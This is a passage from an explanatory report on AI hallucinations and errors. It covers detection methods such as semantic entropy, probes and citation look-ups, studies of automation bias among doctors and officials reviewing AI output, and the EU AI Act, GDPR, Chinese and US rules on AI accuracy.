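The method misses any falsehood that the model repeats consistently. If a misconception is common in the training text, the model may state it ten times out of ten and get an entropy of 0, the same as for a well-known fact. For this reason, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, which popularised the method, aims only at arbitrary errors. The method can also raise false alarms. Ten requests for a good novel about the sea could produce ten different, sensible suggestions and the highest possible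 score.

The main drawback of semantic entropy is that it requires generating and comparing several answers to every question. Long answers are also a problem, because later claims build on earlier ones. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) studied small open models and compared the first false claim in a run with the false claims that immediately followed it. The later ones were almost four times as common, but their semantic entropy was about 30% lower. For example, once a model has written that a fictional judge sat in Virginia, it can confidently describe the judge's career there.

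A probe uses a model's internal activity to detect likely false statements as the model writes, so it doesn't need repeated sampling. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) collected long answers from open models and had Claude search the web to label each name, date and citation as supported or not. They trained a simple classifier to predict these labels from the models' internal activity. The basic version multiplies each internal number by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability, which takes almost no extra computing. On long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, it had an AUC of 0.87 and a more elaborate version reached 0.90, compared with 0.71 for a form of semantic entropy adapted to long text.

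Those figures depend on imperfect labels. When the researchers planted 904 errors in text from Wikipedia, the labelling procedure caught 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged items. The probe also mainly targets invented details, so it may miss a real case cited for the wrong point. And it needs access to a model's internal numbers, which companies rarely give their customers. But probes trained on one model worked on text from others, so a deployer might be able to run a closed model's answers through an open model and probe the open model.

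Disagreement between two different models is another sign that an answer is uncertain, and a deployer can check for it without such access. Demir compared the generative models with "decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. Accepting the best generative model's choice only when a decision model agreed halved its wrong citations, but people then have to review every disagreement. The most cautious decision model, Jev, rejected all the statements in 26% of the items where one was correct, while no generative model did so in more than 8%.

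### Checking against a record

All these signals come from models, and they can show high confidence in a false statement. Checking the statement against a record gives independent evidence. The Free Law Project, an American non-profit, offers a free tool that looks up citations among the more than 18 million in its database, CourtListener, and flags any it cannot find. It would have exposed the fake cases in the Avianca filing within seconds. But, as Hicks points out, a match only shows that a case exists, and someone still has to read the case to learn whether it supports the argument.

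Of the 2,203 court cases in Charlotin's database when Demir consulted it, 933 involved a real authority cited for something it did not support. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) therefore argues that tests should examine whether the cited authority supports each important claim, in the right court and at the right date. That is a much better standard, but no register records which claims each authority supports.

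Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, planted errors in excerpts from real legal briefs and asked AI agents to find them using legal databases and web search. GPT-5 found 84% of the errors, but only 41% of the passages it flagged contained one. Claude Opus 4.8, running in Anthropic's Claude Code, found 63%, and 76% of its flags were right. GPT-5 found 95% of altered quotations and 83% of misrepresented rulings but only 53% of wrong page numbers, partly because free databases often lack the official page numbers. Checking an excerpt, which typically contained two citations, took about 15 steps.

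In ordinary use, a smaller share of the flags would probably be right, because false citations are likely to be rarer than in the test. About a quarter of the test citations were false, compared with 6.6% of the case citations GPT-5.1 produced when the same researchers had it draft legal documents.

Gaps in legal databases also cause false alarms. The test included 132 genuine citations that searches of CourtListener did not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of them as errors and GPT-5 flagged 25%. Canada has a free public database with nearly complete coverage of decisions since 2001, so a case's absence from it is much stronger evidence that the case is made up.

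For calculations, a language model can write a formula or a short program for ordinary software to run, instead of predicting the digits of the answer itself. The software will do the arithmetic correctly, but the model may still write the wrong formula. For example, a program that applies a yearly interest rate every month will overstate a debt. Running the program on a few cases with known answers catches many such mistakes.

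In mathematics, a model can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a computer then checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. A proof that passes is correct, no matter how many failed attempts came before it. This check does not establish whether the formal statement of the theorem matches what the user meant, so a person still has to read that statement, which is usually far shorter than the proof.

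These checks are the strongest of the four remedies, but they cover only part of what people ask. Databases and formal rules can't determine whether a summary gives a witness's doubts enough weight or whether a contract term is reasonable.

### Choosing a remedy

A deployer should first ask whether there is a record or formal rule to check the model's output against, because such a check often takes little effort and does not depend on the model's confidence. The deployer should then estimate how harmful a mistake would be compared with a refusal. For Qwen, the most effective training prevented 17 wrong answers and added 34 refusals per 100 questions, so it was worthwhile only if a mistake was more than about twice as harmful as a refusal. Unlike a tool that suggests headlines, a pharmacy's chatbot easily meets that condition, because a refusal means a call to the pharmacist and a wrong dose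 can kill.

| Task | Record or rule | Cost of a refusal | Sensible starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citing cases in a court filing | Case databases | Low: a lawyer does the search | Retrieval, then a look-up of every citation |
| Answering questions about a firm's own policies | The policies | Low: a colleague answers | Retrieval, with a refusal when the search finds nothing relevant |
| Working out a tax bill | Tax rules and arithmetic | Moderate: someone calculates it by hand | Code, tested on past bills |
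| Suggesting ideas for a speech | None | Higher than the cost of a bad idea | A model that answers freely |

High stakes justify several checks. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* recommends that hospitals use layers of safeguards to reduce a risk that nobody can eliminate. Layers help most when they miss different errors. Two checks that each miss 20% of errors would together miss 4% if their failures were unrelated. Semantic entropy and a probe both depend on how a model behaves, so they may well miss the same false statements when the model makes them confidently. Pairing either of them with a look-up is usually a better use of money than pairing them with each other.

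The hardest cases are those where the stakes are high and there is no record to check the output against, as when a system writes up a medical consultation. Sometimes the deployer can create that record. A clinic, for example, can keep the audio until someone has compared it with the notes.

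## Having people check the output

A clinic that keeps the audio of a consultation still needs someone to compare it with the notes. Most rules on AI depend on a reviewer like this, and EU law requires human oversight for some systems. How well this protects people depends on how many errors the reviewer catches, and in several recent experiments reviewers caught fewer than half.

### The reviewer's arithmetic

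Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong, and a reviewer catches 60% of the errors. She removes 30, and 20 get through. If the system improves until only 10 outputs are wrong, she will meet one error in every 100 outputs instead of one in 20, and may stop looking so hard. *Flow-by-Flow*, a paper on supervising AI output, cites evidence that *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) treats as a warning: human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets. The catch rates below are invented:

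| Wrong outputs per 1,000 | Share caught | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60% | 20 |
| 25 | 60% | 10 |
| 25 | 20% | 20 |
| 10 | 60% | 4 |
| 10 | 20% | 8 |

Halving the system's errors does not reduce the number that get past review if the reviewer's catch rate drops to 20%. A large enough improvement still reduces that number, because if the system produces only 10 wrong outputs, at most 10 can get through even when the reviewer catches none. But at a 20% catch rate, the office pays someone to read 1,000 outputs to remove two of those 10 errors.

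Paying reviewers for accuracy doesn't solve the problem. If 50 of 1,000 outputs contain errors, a reviewer who approves everything unread is 95% accurate, and one who catches 60% of the errors is 98% accurate. With only 10 errors, those figures rise to 99% and 99.6%, so a bonus per point of accuracy would have to be five times as large to reward the same effort. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves in a formal model that if pay depends only on accuracy, the cost of keeping reviewers working grows without limit as the AI improves.

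Reviewers can also add errors. If our reviewer wrongly changes 1% of the 950 good outputs in the first example, she adds nine or ten errors.

### Doctors and wrong advice

In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025) showed 21 pictures of eardrums to 259 Swedish doctors and medical students. The participants had 30 seconds to diagnose each picture, first alone and then with what they took to be AI advice. One of the researchers had made up the advice, which was right for 18 pictures and wrong for three.

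| Participants | Right advice: alone, then with it | Wrong advice: alone, then with it |
|---|---|---|
| All | 67%, 83% | 41%, 25% |
| Medical students | 69%, 83% | 35%, 17% |
| Doctors with 11 or more years' experience | 71%, 87% | 56%, 36% |

When the advice was wrong, participants who had chosen the right diagnosis on their own abandoned it in 174 of 322 cases (54%). The most experienced doctors did so in just under half of cases. Overall accuracy still rose from 64% to 75%. Right advice raised accuracy by 16 percentage points and wrong advice lowered it by 16, so such advice would help on average if it were right more than half the time. Some of the gain may come from seeing the same pictures twice, and the three pictures with wrong advice were already harder to diagnose.

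*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes larger losses in an earlier study of mammograms. In that study, 27 radiologists first saw ten correct suggestions, meant to win their confidence, and then 40 more, of which 12 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

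Chatbot advice can mislead doctors too. In a 2025 trial reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. The recommendations were error-free for half the doctors and contained deliberate errors in three cases for the other half. About 70% of each group consulted them, according to NEJM Clinician. The group given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the group given flawed ones scored 73.3%, a gap of 14 points after adjustment. If the whole gap came from the three flawed cases, the loss on those was about 28 points. Both groups had access to advice, so the trial can't show whether flawed advice was worse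 than none.

Studies of real errors give a milder picture of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with the help of an AI system, which was wrong in 120 of them. The pathologists were right in only 26 of those 120, and in 93 they gave the system's wrong answer. Blind trust alone doesn't explain most of these 93 errors, because in 81 of them the unaided diagnosis had also been wrong. The system's help also turned 477 wrong diagnoses into right ones. Reviewers often get the same cases wrong as the machine, and in those cases even a careful reviewer is a weak safeguard.

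*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence of automation bias when experts did tasks from their own jobs than when paid online participants judged matters they had no stake in. The planted errors were also far more common than a buyer would tolerate in a product, which could make people more suspicious than they would be at work. The experiments may therefore understate how often reviewers miss a rare error.

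### Officials and risk scores

A lawyer who doubts a citation can look it up, but an official who doubts a family's risk score of 17 out of 20 usually has no source to check it against. The official can still check whether the inputs are right and consider facts the inputs leave out. But a loan officer cannot tell from one woman's low score that the model is biased against women.

An experiment by the European Commission's research centre suggests that reviewers often miss bias. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a fair or a biased system. The professionals followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether the system was fair or biased. The EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

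Child protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better. From August 2016, the staff who decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate saw a risk score from 1 to 20. A software fault fed wrong inputs into some of the scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later recalculated the scores in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* and compared them with the decisions on 11,802 reports. When the score shown was between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of the families whose score was too low but only about 30% of the others. They were evidently using other information to judge the danger.

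Staff were worse at spotting scores that were too high. The highest scores marked a family for investigation, which went ahead unless a supervisor agreed to drop it. Staff investigated 66% of all marked families and 57% of those the fault had marked by mistake. But when a family should have been marked and the score shown was more than 12 points too low, staff were about as likely to investigate as when the mark appeared.

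*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial of a similar score in another American county. Teams of about five social workers had access to the score for only some of 4,681 reports, and were free to ignore it. Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated no more families overall and did not just pick those with high scores. The teams' notes suggest that the score spared them a search through the family's history, so they could focus more on the new allegation. The trial is good evidence that people and the score work well together, but the researchers planted no errors, so it does not show whether people can catch a bad score. In the courts, by contrast, *Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026) concludes that such tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

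### Green's objection

Ben Green, of the University of Michigan, thinks that requiring human oversight can do harm. Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, revised 2022) surveys 41 such policies and argues that people mostly cannot do the required checking. The requirement therefore leaves a doubtful system's faults in place while making the system look safe enough to adopt. When something goes wrong, the vendor and the agency can blame the official who approved the output.

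Green's examples include *State v. Loomis*, in which Wisconsin's highest court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score at sentencing, partly because they remained free to disregard it. More recently, the Crown Prosecution Service blamed its invented extradition cases on a human failure to check them. This was reasonable because a lawyer could have looked the cases up in minutes. It would be unfair to blame an official in the same way for missing an error in a risk score, since she would have no means of seeing it.

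The claim that people cannot oversee algorithms does not hold in every setting. Allegheny's staff caught many errors, and Michigan's fraud findings were wrong less often when staff had played some part. But the objection about legitimacy still applies when an agency assumes human review works and never measures it. Green told the *Financial Times*, as quoted by Hindi (2025) in *Green*, that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review. Defenders of oversight reply that this describes bad review, and that agencies can design better review.

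### Designing better review

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts dropped a correct judgment for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. Time pressure did not change that share, but it seemed to make the resulting estimates worse. With so few cases, this is weak evidence. Effort has a clearer effect. In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 participants were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when doing so took extra work. An office that lets staff approve output with one click but requires a written reason for refusing it therefore encourages them to approve.

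The number of figures a reviewer can look up also matters. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) planted errors in financial briefs and limited how many figures an AI reviewer could check. The reviewer caught none of the errors with no look-ups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. People may behave differently, but they also need time to check a figure to find out that it is wrong.

**Authority to refuse.** Staff in Allegheny rejected about a third of the "mandatory" investigations, although each refusal needed a supervisor's approval, and the teams in Grimon and Mills's trial had full discretion. Neither study compared these staff with others who lacked the power to refuse, so the evidence that this power helps is indirect. Authority also lets people reject good advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), 1,592 members of the American public followed incorrect advice in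 9% of trials but rejected correct advice more often. When clinicians in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy Across Clinician Experience* rejected a recommendation that differed from their own diagnosis, they were right only 32% of the time.

**Independent information** has the best support. De-Arteaga and colleagues credit the Allegheny results largely to the staff's access to the original records, which were correct even when the score's inputs were not. The staff had also learned to decide without a score, and people hired since then may not have that skill.

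For chatbots, the equivalent is a source to check. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, found in an experiment with 308 people that sources reduced reliance on wrong answers, while explanations increased reliance on right and wrong answers alike. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, are more hopeful about explanations. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases, with no advice or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4:

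| Advice | Accuracy compared with no advice | Gave the model's wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis alone | +5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| A ranked list of five | +2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points | 30% |

The list of five options did badly, perhaps because it looked complete. Radiologists repeated wrong diagnoses about as often when they saw the model's reasoning as when they saw only its diagnosis, so the reasoning did not obviously help them catch errors. The model was also slightly more accurate when it wrote out its reasoning.

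**Planted errors.** Airports test their security staff by inserting pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of real bags. An office could do the same with AI output. Suppose it adds 40 known errors to the 1,000 outputs that contain 10 real ones, and the reviewer catches 24 of them, or 60%. If she also finds six real errors, there were probably about ten, so about four remain. The reviewer now sees an error about once every 20 outputs, which might keep her alert, and the office has a measured catch rate to show a critic like Green. The office must make the planted errors resemble real ones and remove them all afterwards. For a risk score, it could plant a wrong input, as Allegheny's software fault did by accident. There seems to be no trial of whether planted errors make people better at checking AI output, so the case for them is mostly arithmetic so far.

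### Notices that AI may make mistakes

Most chatbots carry a notice that they may be wrong, and an Italian regulator has insisted on such notices. They cost almost nothing, but there is little reason to expect them to help much. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) points out that people may stop seeing a notice that appears under every answer, or may take it as a sign of honesty and trust the answer more. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested a disclaimer modelled on ChatGPT's alongside other ways of presenting advice. These measures reduced reliance on wrong advice but generally did not make people better at telling when to rely on the model. The researchers suspect that disclaimers work best on new users and in short sessions.

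Lowering people's trust in AI may not be enough to stop them from accepting incorrect output. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small study made up mostly of nurses, participants trusted incorrect recommendations less than correct ones but still accepted half of the incorrect ones.

A warning about a particular answer looks more useful than a general one. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT, half of it deliberately wrong. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, plus an accuracy rating and a red, amber or green light for each recommendation. That group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the general accuracy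 figure and the lights together, so it can't show which of them helped. The ratings were an average from three other language models, and if those models make the same mistake as ChatGPT, the doctor will see a green light beside a wrong diagnosis.

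## What current law requires

Most of the checks and repairs described so far are voluntary. Laws in the EU, China and the United States require some of them, but only for certain systems and sometimes only from a future date. For each law, a compliance officer needs to know whether it covers their system, which errors it concerns, what it requires and when it applies.

### Which systems the EU AI Act covers

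The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines an AI system as one that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. The definition excludes programs that only apply rules written by people. Michigan's MiDAS seems to have been such a program, so the Act would probably not cover a copy of it used in the EU, even if it wrongly accused people.

The accuracy duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because their use is listed in Annex III. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives examples such as software that sorts CVs, scores exams or rates people's credit. The list also covers systems that public bodies use to decide who gets benefits. Other systems are high-risk because they are part of a product that already needs an outside safety assessment, as many medical devices do.

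A provider can claim an exemption for a system on the list by arguing that it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task. A program that sorts job applications by language might qualify, but not if it profiles the applicants. The provider must write down its reasoning before selling the system and enter the system in a public database. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give examples for borderline cases.

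### What a high-risk system must do

Articles 10, 14 and 15 of the EU AI Act contain most of its duties that concern errors.

Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout a system's life. The provider must state the system's level of accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. The system must keep working as well as possible despite errors and inconsistencies. If it keeps learning after its release, the provider must guard against feedback loops like the one that led the benefits office to check only northern claims.

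Article 15 does not name a measure of accuracy, so a provider can choose a flattering one. Epic's revised sepsis alarm, for example, looked much more accurate when researchers counted each hospital stay once than when they judged its current scores. Instructions that quoted only the better figure might satisfy the article but still mislead a hospital. A buyer should specify the measure in the contract.

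Article 10 deals with the data behind a system, and several of its requirements match failures described earlier:

| What the provider must do | Failure it could prevent |
|---|---|
| State what the data are supposed to measure | An algorithm ranks patients by cost instead of illness |
| Look for biases, especially where outputs shape later inputs | An office finds fraud only where it looks |
| Use data that represent the people concerned | A model works badly for a group with few training examples |
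| Take account of the place and setting of use | A pneumonia model fails at a new hospital |

The wording leaves room for judgement, because data must be "sufficiently" representative and free of errors "to the best extent possible". Even representative data can contain a shortcut, since an accurate sample of a region's scans will reflect any misleading habit that all its hospitals share.

Checking for bias often requires sensitive data, such as people's ethnicity, which data protection law restricts. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, extended an existing permission to use such data for this purpose. The permission now covers deployers and providers of other AI systems as well as providers of high-risk ones. They may use the data only where strictly necessary and under strict safeguards.

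Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Reviewers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret or disregard its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, by Laux and Ruschemeier, points out that responsibility is divided unevenly between providers and deployers. The provider must make awareness possible, but the deployer sets the workload and decides how much time a reviewer has. Under Article 26, the deployer must choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

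Awareness is a modest aim, since even the specially trained doctors in the Pakistani trial scored lower when the advice was flawed. Article 14 does not require anyone to measure how many errors reviewers catch. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, it requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before the deployer acts on it. Police and border authorities are exempt where the law considers this requirement disproportionate.

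Some deployers, including public bodies, must also assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before using it. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission is taking comments on a draft template for this assessment until 15 January 2027.

### Who decides what "appropriate" means

The Act leaves the details of "appropriate" accuracy largely to technical standards written by two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission checks each standard against the Act and, if satisfied, lists it in the EU's Official Journal. A system that follows a listed standard is presumed to meet the corresponding requirement.

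The standards are late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* says the Commission requested them in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, which it later extended to August 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed both deadlines. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced that standards could skip the final vote if the preceding public enquiry went well. Comments from that enquiry would then have to wait for the next version. By October 2026, only one of the requested standards had been published. It covers quality management, meaning how a provider runs its organisation, so it doesn't set an acceptable error rate.

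The accuracy standard is at a much earlier stage. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a page from DIN, the German standards body, gives the project's start date as 4 August 2026. Some of the work is probably older, because the committee had earlier planned to treat accuracy and robustness together. The logging standard in the same series had already gone out for public enquiry on 28 May, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg list from July, also includes work on related questions, such as how to evaluate language systems and measure classifier performance.

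Even a finished standard may not set a maximum error rate. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes its scope as terms, concepts, requirements and guidance that are not specific to any sector. Such a standard can specify how providers should test and what they should report, but a single maximum error rate is unlikely to suit both a sepsis alarm and a program that sorts CVs.

The people who write these standards therefore make decisions that legislators left open. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman called for more openness about how they work (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

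A provider can comply without a standard. For most uses on the list, it assesses its own system, without an outside inspector, and must be able to defend its conclusion. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* suggests evidence for the file: documented error rates and limits, reports of tests under difficult conditions, and an alert for drops in performance. It treats whether the accuracy threshold is suitable as a matter of judgement. Comparing the system with a simple baseline and with how the office made decisions before would help support that judgement.

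### When the high-risk duties begin

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them because the standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

If a provider has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can go on selling identical units afterwards. The duties apply only once the design changes significantly, so some older systems may never have to comply. For example, a bank could buy a credit-scoring system in 2029 that has never had to meet Article 15, because the first copy went on sale in November 2027. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design hasn't changed.

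The exemption gives providers a reason to keep old designs unchanged, although a model that nobody updates may become less accurate as conditions change. Providers and regulators may well disagree about whether retraining on new data counts as a design change. A buyer should ask when the first unit went on sale and how the design has changed since.

The Commission may also reduce the AI Act's duties for regulated products. By 2 August 2027 it must specify where existing product law already gives equal protection, and it can limit the Act's matching duties there. The Act's main regime no longer covers machinery, and the Commission must add equivalent requirements to machinery law that apply by 2 August 2028.

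### The ban on predicting crime from a profile

Article 5 of the Act has applied since 2 February 2025. Among other things, it bans AI that predicts whether a person will commit a crime "based solely on" profiling or an assessment of personality. The ban applies no matter how accurate the predictions are.

The word "solely" limits the ban. The Act allows AI that supports a person's judgement about someone's involvement in a crime, if that judgement already rests on verifiable facts linked to the crime. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* stresses that the ban does not cover all crime forecasting. The ban would normally not cover a map that predicts burglaries by street, but it would probably cover a score that predicted criminal fraud only from a claimant's nationality and number of children.

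Many other police uses are high-risk rather than banned. The European Commission's *Law Enforcement* page gives the example of systems that use police reports, victims' statements and other records to judge the risk of domestic violence. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover for a banned practice, and €15 million or 3% for breaking the duties for high-risk systems, whichever is higher in each case.

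### The gap for general chatbots

The accuracy requirement in Article 15 of the EU AI Act applies only to high-risk systems. A chatbot that answers general questions is not high-risk, so the requirement does not apply to it, however often it is wrong. It would not have covered the precedents ChatGPT invented in the Avianca case, even if the lawyers had been practising in Europe. But the Act's list of high-risk systems includes AI that courts use to research facts and law, so the requirement would apply if a judge's research tool invented a precedent.

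Other duties apply to chatbots, but none requires their answers to be true. Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system and to mark generated content as artificial. For systems already on sale by then, the marking duty began on 2 December. Developers of general-purpose models must document them, and those with the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* notes that the postponement left these duties in place.

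An organisation that uses a chatbot must also take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI. Until July 2026 the Act required organisations to ensure, as far as they could, a sufficient level of understanding. Under the amended text, they need not guarantee any particular level.

Under Article 25, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. A company that uses a general chatbot to mark CVs out of ten may therefore become responsible for meeting Articles 10, 14 and 15, though it could not realistically meet Article 10 because it has no access to the training data. It is safer to buy a product intended for recruitment or to avoid using the chatbot to rank candidates.

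### Personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers many cases that the AI Act does not. It has applied since 25 May 2018 to nearly all organisations that handle personal data by computer, including those that use fixed rules like MiDAS's. Its duties fall mainly on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use the data.

Article 5 of the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. The controller must take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay. Article 16 gives people the right to have false data about them corrected, and the controller normally has a month to respond. A false accusation such as the one ChatGPT made against Jonathan Turley is personal data because it concerns an identifiable person.

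The accuracy principle is easier to apply to a predictive system's inputs than to its scores. If an agency records a claimant's wages wrongly, she can prove the mistake with a payslip. But if a system scores her risk of defaulting on a loan at 30%, repaying the loan does not prove the score false. She could more easily object if an official had written "fraudster" in her file because of the score, since the file would present a guess as a fact.

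Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. For contracts and consent, the controller must still let the person obtain a human review, give their side and contest the result. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards.

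Article 22 of the GDPR still applies when an official approves every result without reading it, because the human involvement has to be meaningful. It can also apply to a company that sells a score and leaves the decision to someone else. In 2023 the EU's highest court held that producing a credit score can itself be the automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 left these GDPR rights unchanged. In November 2025 the Commission proposed, in a separate bill, to reword Article 22 so that the contract exception would allow automated decisions even where a person could have made them. Organisations that plan to rely on that exception should follow the bill.

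### Why a model is hard to correct

A benefits agency can correct a wrong date of birth by changing one entry in its database, but a language model has no such entry because training spreads information across billions of numbers. There may also be no false document to remove from the training data, because the date may be a guess.

The developer could retrain the model with the right date, but doing so for each complaint is far too expensive, and the model may still not learn a fact that appears only once. A filter could block answers about the person, but it would also block true statements, and perhaps those about other people with the same name. Retrieving a correct record when a question is asked is often the best remedy, though the wrong association stays in the model and can return when the search fails.

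Researchers have also developed ways to edit a model directly. Suppose a layer of the network multiplies an internal description of a person, k, by a table of weights, W, to produce information about that person. To make it produce the corrected information v, the simplest edit is

W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v. But the edit also changes the result for another person, whose description is m, by

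(v − Wk) · (kᵀm / kᵀk)

If the fraction in brackets is 0.3, the other person's information shifts by 30% of the correction. The fraction is zero only if the two descriptions have nothing in common, which can't be true of every pair because a layer has to represent far more people and things than it has independent directions. Better methods reduce the side effects, but they can still build up over many edits.

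An edit may also fail to update related facts. After a correction to someone's birthday, the model may still give the old star sign, or repeat the old date when a user words the question differently. A controller that promises to "correct the model" should therefore test several wordings of the question and check some neighbouring facts that should not have changed.

### China

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023, directly require providers to take effective steps to make generated content more accurate and reliable, and to improve the truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of their training data. The Measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, but not to companies that use a model only internally.

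The stricter draft of April 2023 would have required generated content to be true and accurate. No language model could have met that requirement, and the final text instead requires providers to make an effort to be accurate. It sets no maximum error rate, so a provider can comply and still produce falsehoods.

China's accuracy duty appears in the same article as a duty to uphold "core socialist values", so officials and fact-checkers may disagree about which answers are false. If an automated decision has a major effect on someone, the country's Personal Information Protection Law gives them the right to an explanation, and the right to refuse the decision if it was made by automated means alone.

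### The United States

The United States has no general law on the accuracy of AI, but some older laws apply regardless of the technology used. For example, the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 requires companies that compile reports on people for lenders, landlords or employers to follow reasonable procedures to assure "maximum possible accuracy". Newer rules cover particular buyers and sectors.

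**Federal purchasing.** An executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, sets conditions for language models that federal agencies buy. The models must be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis, and must acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. This comes unusually close to requiring them to say "I don't know". The order also requires ideological neutrality, which is harder to test. Guidance from the White House budget office in December 2025 gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The guidance relies on contract terms, documentation and a way for users to report bad answers, and sets no maximum error rate. The order does not cover what the same companies sell to the public.

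**Medical devices.** The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires reasonable assurance that medical devices, including software that reads X-rays, are safe and effective. But a 2016 law exempts some software that gives doctors recommendations, provided that it does not analyse images and that the doctor can independently review the reasons for its recommendations. The exemption depends on the kind of human check that failed in many of the experiments described above. FDA guidance from 2022 treated software that warns of sepsis as a device. A January 2026 revision relaxed the agency's approach to some other tools, including certain ones that give a single recommendation.

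**Health records.** Since 1 January 2025, a rule from the health department's technology office (ONC) has required developers of certified patient-record software to let users see 31 pieces of information about any predictive tool they supply, including its intended use, how the developer tested it and how well it performed. If nobody has validated the tool on outside data, the developer must say so. That notice would have helped hospitals considering Epic's first sepsis alarm. In December 2025 ONC proposed removing these requirements as a burden on developers. A hospital that relies on the disclosures should require them in its contract with the developer, so that it still gets them if the rule is repealed.

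**Evidence in court.** In August 2025 the committee that drafts federal court rules published a proposed Rule 707 for comment. The rule would apply when a party offers machine output without an expert, if that output would count as expert testimony coming from a person. The party would have to show that the output rests on sufficient data and on reliable methods, reliably applied. Simple scientific instruments would be exempt. The rule would not cover invented precedents, because a citation in a brief is legal argument, not evidence. Comments closed in February 2026. The remaining steps include approval by the Supreme Court and a period for Congress to object, so the rule cannot take effect before December 2027.

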